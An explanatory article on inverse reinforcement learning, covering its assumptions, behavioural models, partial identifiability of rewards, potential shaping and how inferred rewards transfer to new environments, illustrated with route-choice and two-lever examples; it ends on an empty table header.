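# The assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning: fixed environments, near-optimal demonstrators and the many rewards that fit the same behaviour

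## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what does it take for granted?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a machine learning method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In IRL, researchers start with a record of behaviour and look for a reward function that would account for it. Engineers have used the method to teach robots skills that are easier to show than to describe, and biologists have used it to model animals. It is also a natural way to try to find out what people want without asking them.

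A driver crosses a city every morning, either by a motorway that takes 20 minutes and charges a toll or by a free back road that takes 22. An observer learns almost nothing from seeing the driver take the back road once, but can get a fair idea of how much money a minute is worth to the driver from a year of trips in which the back road is two minutes slower on some days and fifteen on others.

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, made the same kind of inference from 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Their largest reward function had 360 million adjustable numbers, nearly all attached to single links in the world's road network. The learned reward reproduced about 50 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with about 43 per cent for a hand-tuned rule that took the fastest route, with penalties for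 things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

### The decision problem

IRL researchers usually describe the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour they observe) as acting in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S (for a driver, stretches of road) and a set of actions A (the turns available at the end of each stretch). Its dynamics, P(s′|s,a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a road map these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because each turn always leads to the same stretch of road. They can lie between 0 and 1 when the outcome is uncertain, as when a taxi driver waits for the next fare. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

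The reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect when starting in s and following π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same total for a demonstrator who takes action a first and follows π from then on:

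Q^π(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

Here E averages over the next states s′ that the dynamics allow. The highest achievable values, V* and Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ], with V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a)

This equation has exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. For the driver, Q*(s, left) is the value of turning left in state s and then driving as well as possible.

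### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, and also argued that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. If roads become more slippery, a driver's memorised manoeuvres may be useless, but the goal of arriving quickly and safely stays the same.

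Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The input is the whole MDP except for the reward, plus either the demonstrator's full policy or a finite set of observed trajectories. The output is a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty: many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal.

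The idea behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predates the name. In 1964 Rudolf Kálmán asked when a linear control system is optimal, and his question led to the engineering field of inverse optimal control. In econometrics, John Rust extended models of one-off choices to sequences of choices in 1987. The resulting tradition, dynamic discrete choice, reached nearly the same equations as IRL, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

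### From reward to behaviour and back

Predicting behaviour from a reward function requires a behavioural model, which is a rule for how an agent with that reward would act. The model takes a reward function, the dynamics and the discount factor, and returns a policy. IRL always inverts such a model, so the same behaviour yields a different reward if the model changes. Most of the literature relies on one of three behavioural models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

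The simplest model of the demonstrator is the optimality model, which Ng and Russell used. It assumes that the demonstrator takes an action in state s only if that action maximises Q*(s,a), and that it may choose between tied actions with any probabilities. This model fits real data poorly. A single mistake rules out every reward function under which that action is suboptimal, and after enough mistakes only trivial candidates remain, such as the all-zero reward.

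The Boltzmann-rational model lets the demonstrator err, but makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Suppose the reward is minus the minutes spent and the two routes have Q* values of −20 and −22. The driver takes the faster route about 73 per cent of the time with β = 0.5 and about 98 per cent with β = 2. As β grows, the driver's choices approach optimal ones, and at β = 0 the driver picks either route with equal probability. Only the gap between the Q* values affects the choice, so observed frequencies give information about the gap but not about the values themselves.

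In the maximum causal entropy model the demonstrator maximises something slightly different from reward. Each step brings the reward plus a bonus αH(π(·|s)), where H, the entropy −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy under this objective is

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s,a′)/α)

where Q_soft solves the soft Bellman equation:

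Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ α log Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s′,a′)/α) ]

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the log of a sum of exponentials, a smooth approximation, replaces the maximum. As α shrinks to zero, the approximation approaches the maximum. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that "causal" entropy is conditioned on what the agent knows at the time and counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. If the bonus also covered randomness in the outcomes, the modelled agent would favour actions simply because their outcomes were uncertain.

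Gleave and Toyer treat the entropy bonus as a device that lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that every demonstration has some probability. Skalse and Abate interpret it more psychologically, suggesting that rewarding randomness roughly captures a preference for plans that still work after a mistake. For example, a train journey with several tight connections may be slightly faster than the direct train when all goes well, but someone who knows that they make mistakes will tend to take the direct train.

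The last two formulas look alike but treat the future differently. The Boltzmann-rational driver rates a turn only by the best route that follows it, while the maximum causal entropy driver rates it by all the routes that follow it. Suppose a left turn leads to one route home, a right turn leads to a fork with two, and all three routes are equally good (with no discounting, for simplicity). The Boltzmann-rational driver sees two equally good turns and then two equally good branches, so takes the three routes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The maximum causal entropy driver takes each route with probability 1/3.

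An observer trying to infer a driver's reward sees the driver use the three routes equally often, so right turns outnumber left turns two to one. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the observer infers that the routes are equally attractive. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 instead implies that the right turn is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than the left, so an observer using it concludes that the driver likes something about the roads on the right.

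Barnes and colleagues have some evidence about which model describes real drivers better. Their algorithm considers all routes for a set number of steps and only the best route after that, so a one-step horizon gives the Boltzmann-rational model and an unlimited one gives maximum entropy. A horizon of ten steps worked best. They suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing many options nearby and approximating beyond. But the gain in accuracy over the next-best method was only 0.4 per cent for cars, which is weak support for a claim about psychology.

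### Mistakes or hidden reasons?

Dynamic discrete choice derives the soft equations without invoking mistakes or entropy. In Rust's version, the driver always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a private extra, ε(a), which the driver sees and the observer does not. The extras change from moment to moment, so the driver's choices look random to the observer. If the extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve, chosen because it keeps the formulas simple), then the probability that action a has the highest value is exactly the softmax formula above, and the expected value of the best action is the log of a sum of exponentials.

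Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence in full. If the Gumbel extras have mean zero and unit scale in one model, and α = 1 in the other, the same reward function and discount factor produce the same action values, policy and distribution over trajectories in both. No amount of data on states and actions can therefore distinguish the two models.

Under the entropy reading, a driver who leaves the motorway one exit early has usually made a slip, whereas under the econometric reading the driver had a reason. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) takes the econometric view of drivers in a large Brazilian city, assuming that they act optimally and that their choices look random because an outsider does not observe their exact rewards. The difference doesn't matter for predicting traffic, but whether to help the driver "correct" the early exit depends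 on it. The fitted reward function is the same under both readings, so it cannot show which one is right.

### The list of assumptions

The standard models also make the same seven assumptions about the world and the demonstrator, though some methods relax one or another of them.

1. The observer knows the dynamics, and the dynamics do not change. Arora and Doshi list fully known transition probabilities among the inputs of classical IRL. Maps have errors, however, and roads close. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a convenient road as private property because it had a gate, and the gate never closed. Drivers went on using the road. Barnes and colleagues' algorithm could adjust rewards but not the map, so it attached a large positive reward to the gated stretch.

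2. The demonstrator believes those same dynamics. Economists call this rational expectations. A commuter who has not heard of the new bypass looks, to an observer who has, like someone who dislikes it. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis, where the reward is hardly in doubt (the server wants to win the game), so that the researchers could infer beliefs instead. They traced poor choices of serve to the players' distorted beliefs about their chances.

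3. The observer knows the discount factor. A driver who skips a detour to a cheap petrol station may not care about money, or may care about it and give little weight to next week's. A single γ also implies that the rate of discounting is constant. Skalse and Abate point to a long line of behavioural research in which people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Such a person resolves on Sunday to leave early on Monday and on Monday stays in bed.

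4. The policy is stationary: the same state always brings the same probabilities of action. Gleave and Toyer note that this is natural for a task without an end, where every moment looks like every other, and that with a finite horizon the policy may depend on the time step. A taxi driver near the end of a shift starts to avoid fares that lead away from home. Learning breaks the assumption too. Pan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, found that drivers may change their preferences over habits while they get to know their surroundings.

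5. The demonstrator acts optimally, apart from random noise. Noise of this kind has no memory and no direction. A driver who overrates motorways because they feel fast makes the same error every morning, and the observer records a taste for motorways. The models also assume that only the average matters, so that with reward equal to minus the minutes spent, a certain 30 minutes is exactly as good as a coin toss between 20 and 40. Many people would pay to avoid the coin toss.

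6. One fixed reward function, which looks only at the current step, explains everything. Somebody who likes the coast road but not twice in a day breaks this, because the worth of the road depends on where they have already been. So does a car with two drivers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains proofs that there are tasks which no reward of this step-by-step kind can capture.

7. The observer sees the whole state. The driver knows that the tank is almost empty or that the baby has just fallen asleep, and a GPS trace shows neither. Rust's private extras allow for hidden factors, but in the standard version only for those that come afresh at each step. A sleeping baby lasts the whole trip. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and say that modellers make it for the sake of computation.

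Each of these assumptions rules out a possible explanation of the behaviour. Suppose a driver never takes a certain bridge. She may dislike it, but she may also think it is still closed for repairs, have formed her habit before it opened, or know something about the evening traffic that the observer does not. An IRL algorithm that makes all of these assumptions can use only the first explanation, so it attributes her avoidance of the bridge entirely to her reward function.

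### Copying a skill and finding out what someone wants

This does far less harm when the reward is used for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert, than when the aim is to find out what reward a natural system optimises. Ng and Russell had already named both purposes.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because, when the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes and tolls, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore achieves the same value without knowing the weights. For example, if the expert averages 21 minutes and £1 in tolls per trip, a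 policy with the same averages does exactly as well by the expert's reward, whether the expert values a minute at 10p or at £5.

Errors in the inferred reward also matter less when predicting familiar behaviour, for the related reason that anyone can check the predictions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, learned the route preferences of over 25 taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of driving. They tested the model on the next turn, the route to a known destination and the destination of a half-finished trip, all of which could be compared with where the taxi went. Barnes and colleagues accept that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, despite much filtering of the data. This fault is tolerable in a navigation service as long as the routes are good.

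Preference inference has no such check, because nobody observes the reward. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction: an imitator can tolerate errors in the inferred preferences, but someone who wants to understand the demonstrator's motives needs them to be as faithful as possible. The inferred preferences also have to hold in situations that the data do not cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used the estimate to work out what they would do, and how well off they would be, under other taxes. A model that only reproduced existing behaviour could not have answered either question.

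In the Nottingham example, the large reward on the gated road works for imitation because it offsets the error in the map, so the app recommends the road that drivers actually take. It is misleading as an estimate of preferences, because it implies that drivers in Nottingham place an unusually high value on passing a gate. If someone corrected the map but kept the learned reward, the reward would no longer have an error to offset, and the app would overvalue the road.

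## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Even if all seven assumptions hold, the observer cannot work out a single reward function from behaviour. With a perfect map, a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the behavioural model predicts, and unlimited data, the observer would know the probability of every action in every state, but could still only narrow the reward down to a set. This is called partial identifiability. The rewards in the set can describe people with quite different tastes.

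### Two levers

We can see the whole difficulty in a very small decision problem. The demonstrator starts in a lobby, s0, with two levers. Lever a leads to room X and lever b to room Y. The demonstrator then stays in that room forever, and the only action there is to wait. The discount factor is 0.9.

Reward 1 pays 1 for pulling lever a and nothing for anything else, so Q(a) = 1 and Q(b) = 0.

Reward 2 charges 8 for pulling lever a and pays 1 for every step in room X. A payment of 1 per step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to someone already in the room. From the lobby it is one step away, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9:

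Q(a) = −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and Q(b) = 0

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with temperature α = 1/β = 1 pulls lever a with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 73 per cent, under either reward. The maximum causal entropy model gives the same figure, because the rooms offer no choices and so add no entropy bonus. Even after watching a million people with each reward, an observer would find no systematic difference between the two groups' behaviour.

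Yet these people want different things. Those with Reward 1 like pulling the lever and don't care where it leads, while those with Reward 2 put up with an unpleasant lever for the sake of the room. The same behaviour could even come from people who hate the room. If pulling lever a gives a reward of 10 and each step in X gives −1, then Q(a) = 10 − 9 = 1 again. Similarly, someone who runs every morning may enjoy running, or may dislike it and enjoy being fit.

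### What optimal behaviour rules out

Ng and Russell gave the first exact description of the matching rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, using the optimality model and rewards that depend only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start the derivation from Bellman's equation. R is a column of numbers holding the reward of each state, and P_a is the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to each other state. P_π is the same table for someone who follows the policy π. The value of following π is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

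The policy is optimal exactly when the demonstrator cannot gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the action, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the policy's next state must be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

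There is one such inequality for each state and action. For a demonstrator who always pulls lever a, room X is worth 10 times its reward per step and so is room Y, and the whole condition shrinks to R(X) ≥ R(Y). The lobby's reward can be anything. (Rewards 1 and 2 do not even appear on this list, because they attach payments to a lever.)

The all-zero reward always satisfies the inequalities, because it turns each one into 0 ≥ 0. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that watching the demonstrator in more environments does not rule this reward out, since it satisfies the inequalities there too. An agent that really is indifferent to everything may also behave exactly like one that wants to reach room X, so an algorithm that gives the right answer for the first must give the wrong answer for the second. Amin and Singh therefore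 do not require an algorithm to identify indifferent agents.

Amin and Singh also separate ambiguity that is only a matter of units from ambiguity that is not. Four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment as four with rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second. They compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. The lobby's reward, by contrast, is ambiguous because the recorded behaviour is too limited to determine it. A demonstrator who gets 100 per step in the lobby and one who gets 0 both pull lever a, provided that they prefer X to Y, but they would behave differently if someone built a door from the rooms back to the lobby.

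Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two rewards that fit the behaviour also fits it. The zero reward always fits, so an observer can shrink any matching reward towards zero and the result still fits.

Even more reward functions fit the same behaviour if rewards can also depend on the action. A reward of 1 for the demonstrator's action in each state and 0 for any other action makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, whatever deterministic policy it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest that any positive rewards for the demonstrator's actions would work, but this is not always true. Waiting is the only possible action in room Y, so their method would allow a reward of 1,000 per step for it, which would make lever b the better choice. Using the same positive reward in every state avoids this problem.

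### Potential shaping

Reward 2 comes from Reward 1 by an operation that works in any environment. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and add the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path of T steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

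Each intermediate state's potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same discount, so the sum reduces to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The total reward of every path that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the lever example, if Φ(X) = −10 and the other two potentials are zero, the reward for pulling lever a becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −8. The reward for a step in X becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1. Nothing else changes, and the result is Reward 2.

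Shaping does not change the behaviour of noisy demonstrators either. It lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), and the softmax formula depends only on the differences between the values. In the maximum causal entropy model, the future enters through the log of a sum of exponentials. Kang shows that the potentials still cancel, because adding a constant to every action value in a state adds the same constant to the log of the sum.

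Setting the potential Φ to the same value in every state adds a constant to the reward of every step. With γ = 0.9, for example, Φ = −10 adds exactly 1. This is why adding a constant to the reward does not change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, it may change the best behaviour, because an agent that earns 1 for each step before the end has a reason to delay the end. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the potential to be zero in states where the task is over.

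Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked this out for ordinary reinforcement learning, where it is useful rather than a nuisance. Programmers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. If an agent earns a point for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points by pacing back and forth. Deriving the points from a potential prevents this, because pacing then earns nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this kind of shaping is the only change that doesn't make the agent choose badly in any environment.

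That converse limits the ambiguity in IRL less than one might hope. The programmer wants a guarantee for environments that may be unknown, whereas the observer needs the reward to fit only one known environment. With an optimal demonstrator, many rewards fit that are not shaped versions of each other, as the inequality R(X) ≥ R(Y) shows. With a noisy demonstrator, the set of rewards that fit is much smaller, and shaping accounts for nearly all of it.

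### A reward that restates the policy

For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, one matching reward is available without any calculation:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

We can check this by assuming that every state has value zero under this reward. The future then contributes nothing, so the value of each action is its immediate reward, α log π(a|s). The value of the state is α times the log of the sum of the exponentials of the action values divided by α, which is α log Σ_a π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, matching the assumption. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so these are the correct values. Putting the action values into the softmax formula gives back π.

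For the levers this reward charges 0.31 for pulling a and 1.31 for pulling b, and nothing for waiting in either room. The gap between the levers is 1, as it has to be. Taken at face value, the demonstrator dislikes pulling levers, dislikes the unpopular lever more, and never needs to think about the future. (For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the same trick works after subtracting the log-probability of the most likely action in each state, which makes the charges 0 and 1.)

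The reward log π only restates the demonstrator's policy π. Such a reward exists for every policy that gives each action some chance, including one generated at random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers a standard IRL method that searches for the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour looks least suboptimal. When the method can choose among all rewards of the log π form, the search is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the observed actions by maximum likelihood, which is imitation without a reward. A good fit is therefore not evidence that an algorithm has found what the demonstrator wants.

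### How large the set is

The log π reward is also the starting point for finding all the others. In the maximum causal entropy model, the log-probability of an action, times α, equals the action's value minus the state's value. Writing out the action's value as immediate reward plus discounted future gives

α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

and moving the terms around gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

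Any reward that produces π must have this form, with V as its own value function. Cao and colleagues also proved the converse, that substituting any function v of the state for V in the formula gives exactly one reward that produces π and has v as its value function. The observer knows π and the dynamics but can learn nothing about v from behaviour. In their account, this is because the demonstrator's choices depend only on each action's total value, which combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads.

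The rewards met so far all come from this formula with different choices of v:

| Reward | Pulling a | Pulling b | Each step in X | Each step in Y | v(s0), v(X), v(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1: likes the lever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.31, 0, 0 |
| Reward 2: likes room X | −8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.31, 10, 0 |
| Hates room X, loves the lever | 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.31, −10, 0 |
| log π | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

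The value of the lobby is 1.31 in the first three rows, and not 1, because it includes the bonus for randomness.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n × (k − 1) in total. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. Ten states with three actions each have 30 unknown rewards and 20 independent observations, so the observer can choose 10 numbers freely. The lever example has four unknown rewards and one observation (the 73 per cent), which leaves three free numbers, one each for the lobby and the two rooms.

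Adding states doesn't improve the ratio. A longer record doesn't either, because it makes the 20 observations more precise but doesn't add new ones.

The result first appeared in econometrics. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities in dynamic discrete choice models essentially only when they differ by a potential. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the same formula, with log π as the base reward and a free function of the state added to it. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the theorem, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, from finite sets of states and actions to very general ones, including continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. They reached almost the same conclusion, that the observer can determine the reward up to potential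 shaping and up to changes in places that the demonstrator has no chance of visiting.

### Rewards that depend on the outcome

So far the reward for a step has depended only on the state and the action, but it is often more natural to let it depend on the outcome too. For example, a taxi driver who joins the airport queue cares whether the next passenger wants to go across the city or round the corner.

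Suppose lever a is faulty and leads to room X 80 per cent of the time and to room Y otherwise. Reward 1 still gives 1 for the pull, whichever room follows. Another reward gives 1.25 if the pull leads to X and nothing if it leads to Y. A third gives nothing for X and 5 for Y. All three average 1 per pull, so Q(a) = 1 under each and the demonstrator behaves identically. An observer can't tell whether the demonstrator prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent.

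Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, which means moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the mean reward the same. When an action has only one possible outcome, as in the original lever problem, there is no reward to move, but the reward for impossible outcomes can still be anything. For example, the reward for pulling a working lever a and landing in Y could be a million, because that never happens.

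They proved that, for noisy demonstrators, two reward functions on transitions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy policy. This is slightly surprising, because the two models can lead an observer to different conclusions from the same data, as they did with the driver's three routes home. The models match a given policy with different rewards, but the same changes to those rewards leave the policy unchanged.

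With ten states and three actions, there are 300 possible transitions and so 300 unknown rewards, but only 20 independent observations, which leaves 280 free numbers.

Theorists seem to differ on whether the extra freedom matters. Cao and colleagues remark that letting rewards depend on the outcome adds no generality in a fixed environment, because each action's reward can be replaced by its average over the possible outcomes. Skalse and Abate object that looking only at state-action rewards misses important structure. I think both are right, because the average depends on the odds of each outcome. The average is all that matters while those odds stay the same, but it is no longer enough once they change, for example when someone repairs the lever.

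### Why a perfect demonstrator reveals less

In these models, mistakes make the observer's task easier, because the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the demonstrator makes it. If a demonstrator at temperature 1 pulls lever a 52.5 per cent of the time, the gap in reward between the levers is 0.1. At 73 per cent the gap is 1, and at 95 per cent it is 3. A perfectly optimal demonstrator pulls lever a every time in all three cases, so the observer learns which lever is better but not by how much.

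Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for the optimal case. They assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so that an action missing from the record must be a worse one. (This rules out the all-zero reward unless the demonstrator tries everything.) A second reward R₂ then fits the behaviour if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

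E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that the demonstrator takes. Ψ plays the part of the value function under R₂. For a noisy demonstrator, the corresponding condition is an equation for every action. Here it is an equation only for the actions taken, and for the rest it is an inequality, which a large enough penalty always satisfies. Starting from Reward 1, one can charge 1 for pulling lever b, or a million, and the optimal demonstrator carries on pulling lever a.

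With ten states and three actions, a reward function has 30 values. A noisy demonstrator's behaviour gives 20 equations, which leave 10 of those values free. An optimal demonstrator with one best action in each state gives 20 inequalities. These rule out some reward functions, but all 30 values can still vary independently, at least a little.

The extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of the noise. If the demonstrator chooses the better lever 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random, lever a gets 95 per cent of the pulls whether the gap is 0.001 or 1,000, so the observer can't infer the size of the gap from the mistakes. An observer who wrongly applied the softmax formula would calculate a gap of 3 in both cases. Even when the softmax formula is right, the observer needs the correct temperature to infer the gap. A demonstrator with a gap of 10 and a temperature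 of 10 pulls lever a 73 per cent of the time, just like one with a gap of 1 and a temperature of 1.

### Places that the demonstrator never visits

A policy specifies what the demonstrator would do in every state, but a record of behaviour, however long, covers only the states the demonstrator has visited.

In theory, an unlimited record of a noisy demonstrator's trajectories reveals almost as much about the reward as the full policy does, because such a demonstrator eventually tries every action and so reaches every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues proved that using trajectories instead of the policy adds only one kind of ambiguity, which is that unreachable transitions can have any reward. If the building has a third room that neither lever opens, the trajectories are compatible with any reward for entering it.

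An optimal demonstrator leaves much more of the reward function undetermined. Someone who always pulls lever a never sees the inside of room Y, although it is only one pull away. The reward there can take any value that doesn't make lever b worth pulling. With Reward 1 for everything else, the reward in room Y could be −1,000 per step. It could also be 0.1 per step, which is worth 0.9 from the lobby and is not quite enough to make the demonstrator switch levers, but it could not be 0.2, which is worth 1.8. The observer can remove even that limit by adjusting the reward for the lever too. Room Y can have a reward of 10 per step if pulling lever b has a reward of −100, since −100 + 90 is still less than 1.

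If room Y contains a red button and a blue button, an observer of the optimal demonstrator has no evidence about which one they would press. The noisy demonstrator enters room Y 27 per cent of the time, so an observer soon learns which button they would press.

The same gap appears in a more technical form when states are continuous. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, the reward can change freely on any set of states and actions that the demonstrator visits with probability zero. If a car's speed varies smoothly, the probability that it is exactly 60 kilometres an hour at a given moment may be zero. The observer could then attach any reward to that exact speed, however implausible, without changing the predicted behaviour.

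With a finite record, the noisy demonstrator's advantage also shrinks as the stakes rise. If the gap between the levers is 10, a demonstrator at temperature 1 pulls lever b about once in 22,000 tries. Someone who made the choice once a day would visit room Y about once in 60 years. Records of behaviour likewise contain few examples of anything that people take great care to avoid. For example, years of careful driving are good evidence that drivers would rather not crash, but they provide almost no evidence about which of two crashes drivers would prefer.

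## Does it matter which matching reward is chosen?

The choice of matching reward doesn't matter as long as the demonstrator is noisy in the way the behavioural model assumes and the reward is used only in the environment where the observer collected the data. But in a new environment, two rewards that fit the data equally well can lead to opposite actions.

### In the same environment

A policy that pulls lever a with probability p is worth p under Reward 1, which gives 1 for the pull. Under Reward 2, which subtracts 8 for the pull and gives 1 for every step in room X, the policy is worth p × (−8 + 9), which is also p. Both rewards rank all possible policies in the same order, so a machine that maximises either one will pull lever a.

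Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. The rewards that fit the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so they always rank policies the same way.

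They also give the same difference in value between any two policies. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and S′-redistribution doesn't change it. This allows van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, to compare policies without working out what the demonstrator wants. They use log π as the reward, which, like Reward 1, makes lever a worth 1 more than lever b. A reward based only on a doctor's habits is therefore enough to compare two treatment plans by the doctor's own standards, provided that patients respond as before and the doctor's choices fit the model.

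If the demonstrator is optimal, we can be less sure that the matching rewards agree. Suppose the lobby has a third lever, c, and the demonstrator always pulls a. One reward that fits gives 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for c. Another gives 1 for a, 0 for b and 0.9 for c. They agree on the best lever but disagree about the second best. Skalse and Abate proved that such disagreements are possible in every environment larger than a single state with two actions, and they expect the disagreements to be large in most cases.

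The choice of reward makes no difference if the machine can do exactly what the demonstrator did. It matters if lever a jams, if the machine is too weak to pull it, or if training stops before the machine has found the best policy. A machine with the first reward would then pull lever b and earn nothing, even though the demonstrator may have valued lever c at 0.9. An observer who can't rule out the all-zero reward has a worse problem, because that reward gives a machine no reason to choose lever a over the others.

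### In a new environment

Now suppose a builder swaps the two rooms in the original example, so that lever a leads to Y and lever b to X. Reward 1 still pays 1 for lever a and nothing for lever b. Under Reward 2, lever a now costs 8 and leads to a room that pays nothing, while lever b is free and leads to the room worth 9 from the lobby:

Q(a) = −8 + 0 = −8, and Q(b) = 0 + 9 = 9

Each reward's best lever is now the other's worst. A machine that learned Reward 1 from someone who had Reward 2 would pull lever a for them and get them −8 when 9 was available. The two rewards also predict very different behaviour. At temperature 1, someone with Reward 1 still pulls lever a 73 per cent of the time, while someone with Reward 2 pulls it about once in 24 million tries. Likewise, if a pill could keep people fit, those who run because they enjoy it would carry on, and those who run only to be fit would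 stop.

A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. If the layout stays as it was originally but γ is lowered to 0.5, a reward of 1 per step is worth only 2 from inside the room and 1 from the lobby. Under Reward 2, lever a is then worth −8 + 1 = −7, and lever b is the better choice. This could easily happen in practice, because a machine's designer may give it a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate remark that researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

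| Reward | Original: a, b | Rooms swapped: a, b | Original layout, γ = 0.5: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
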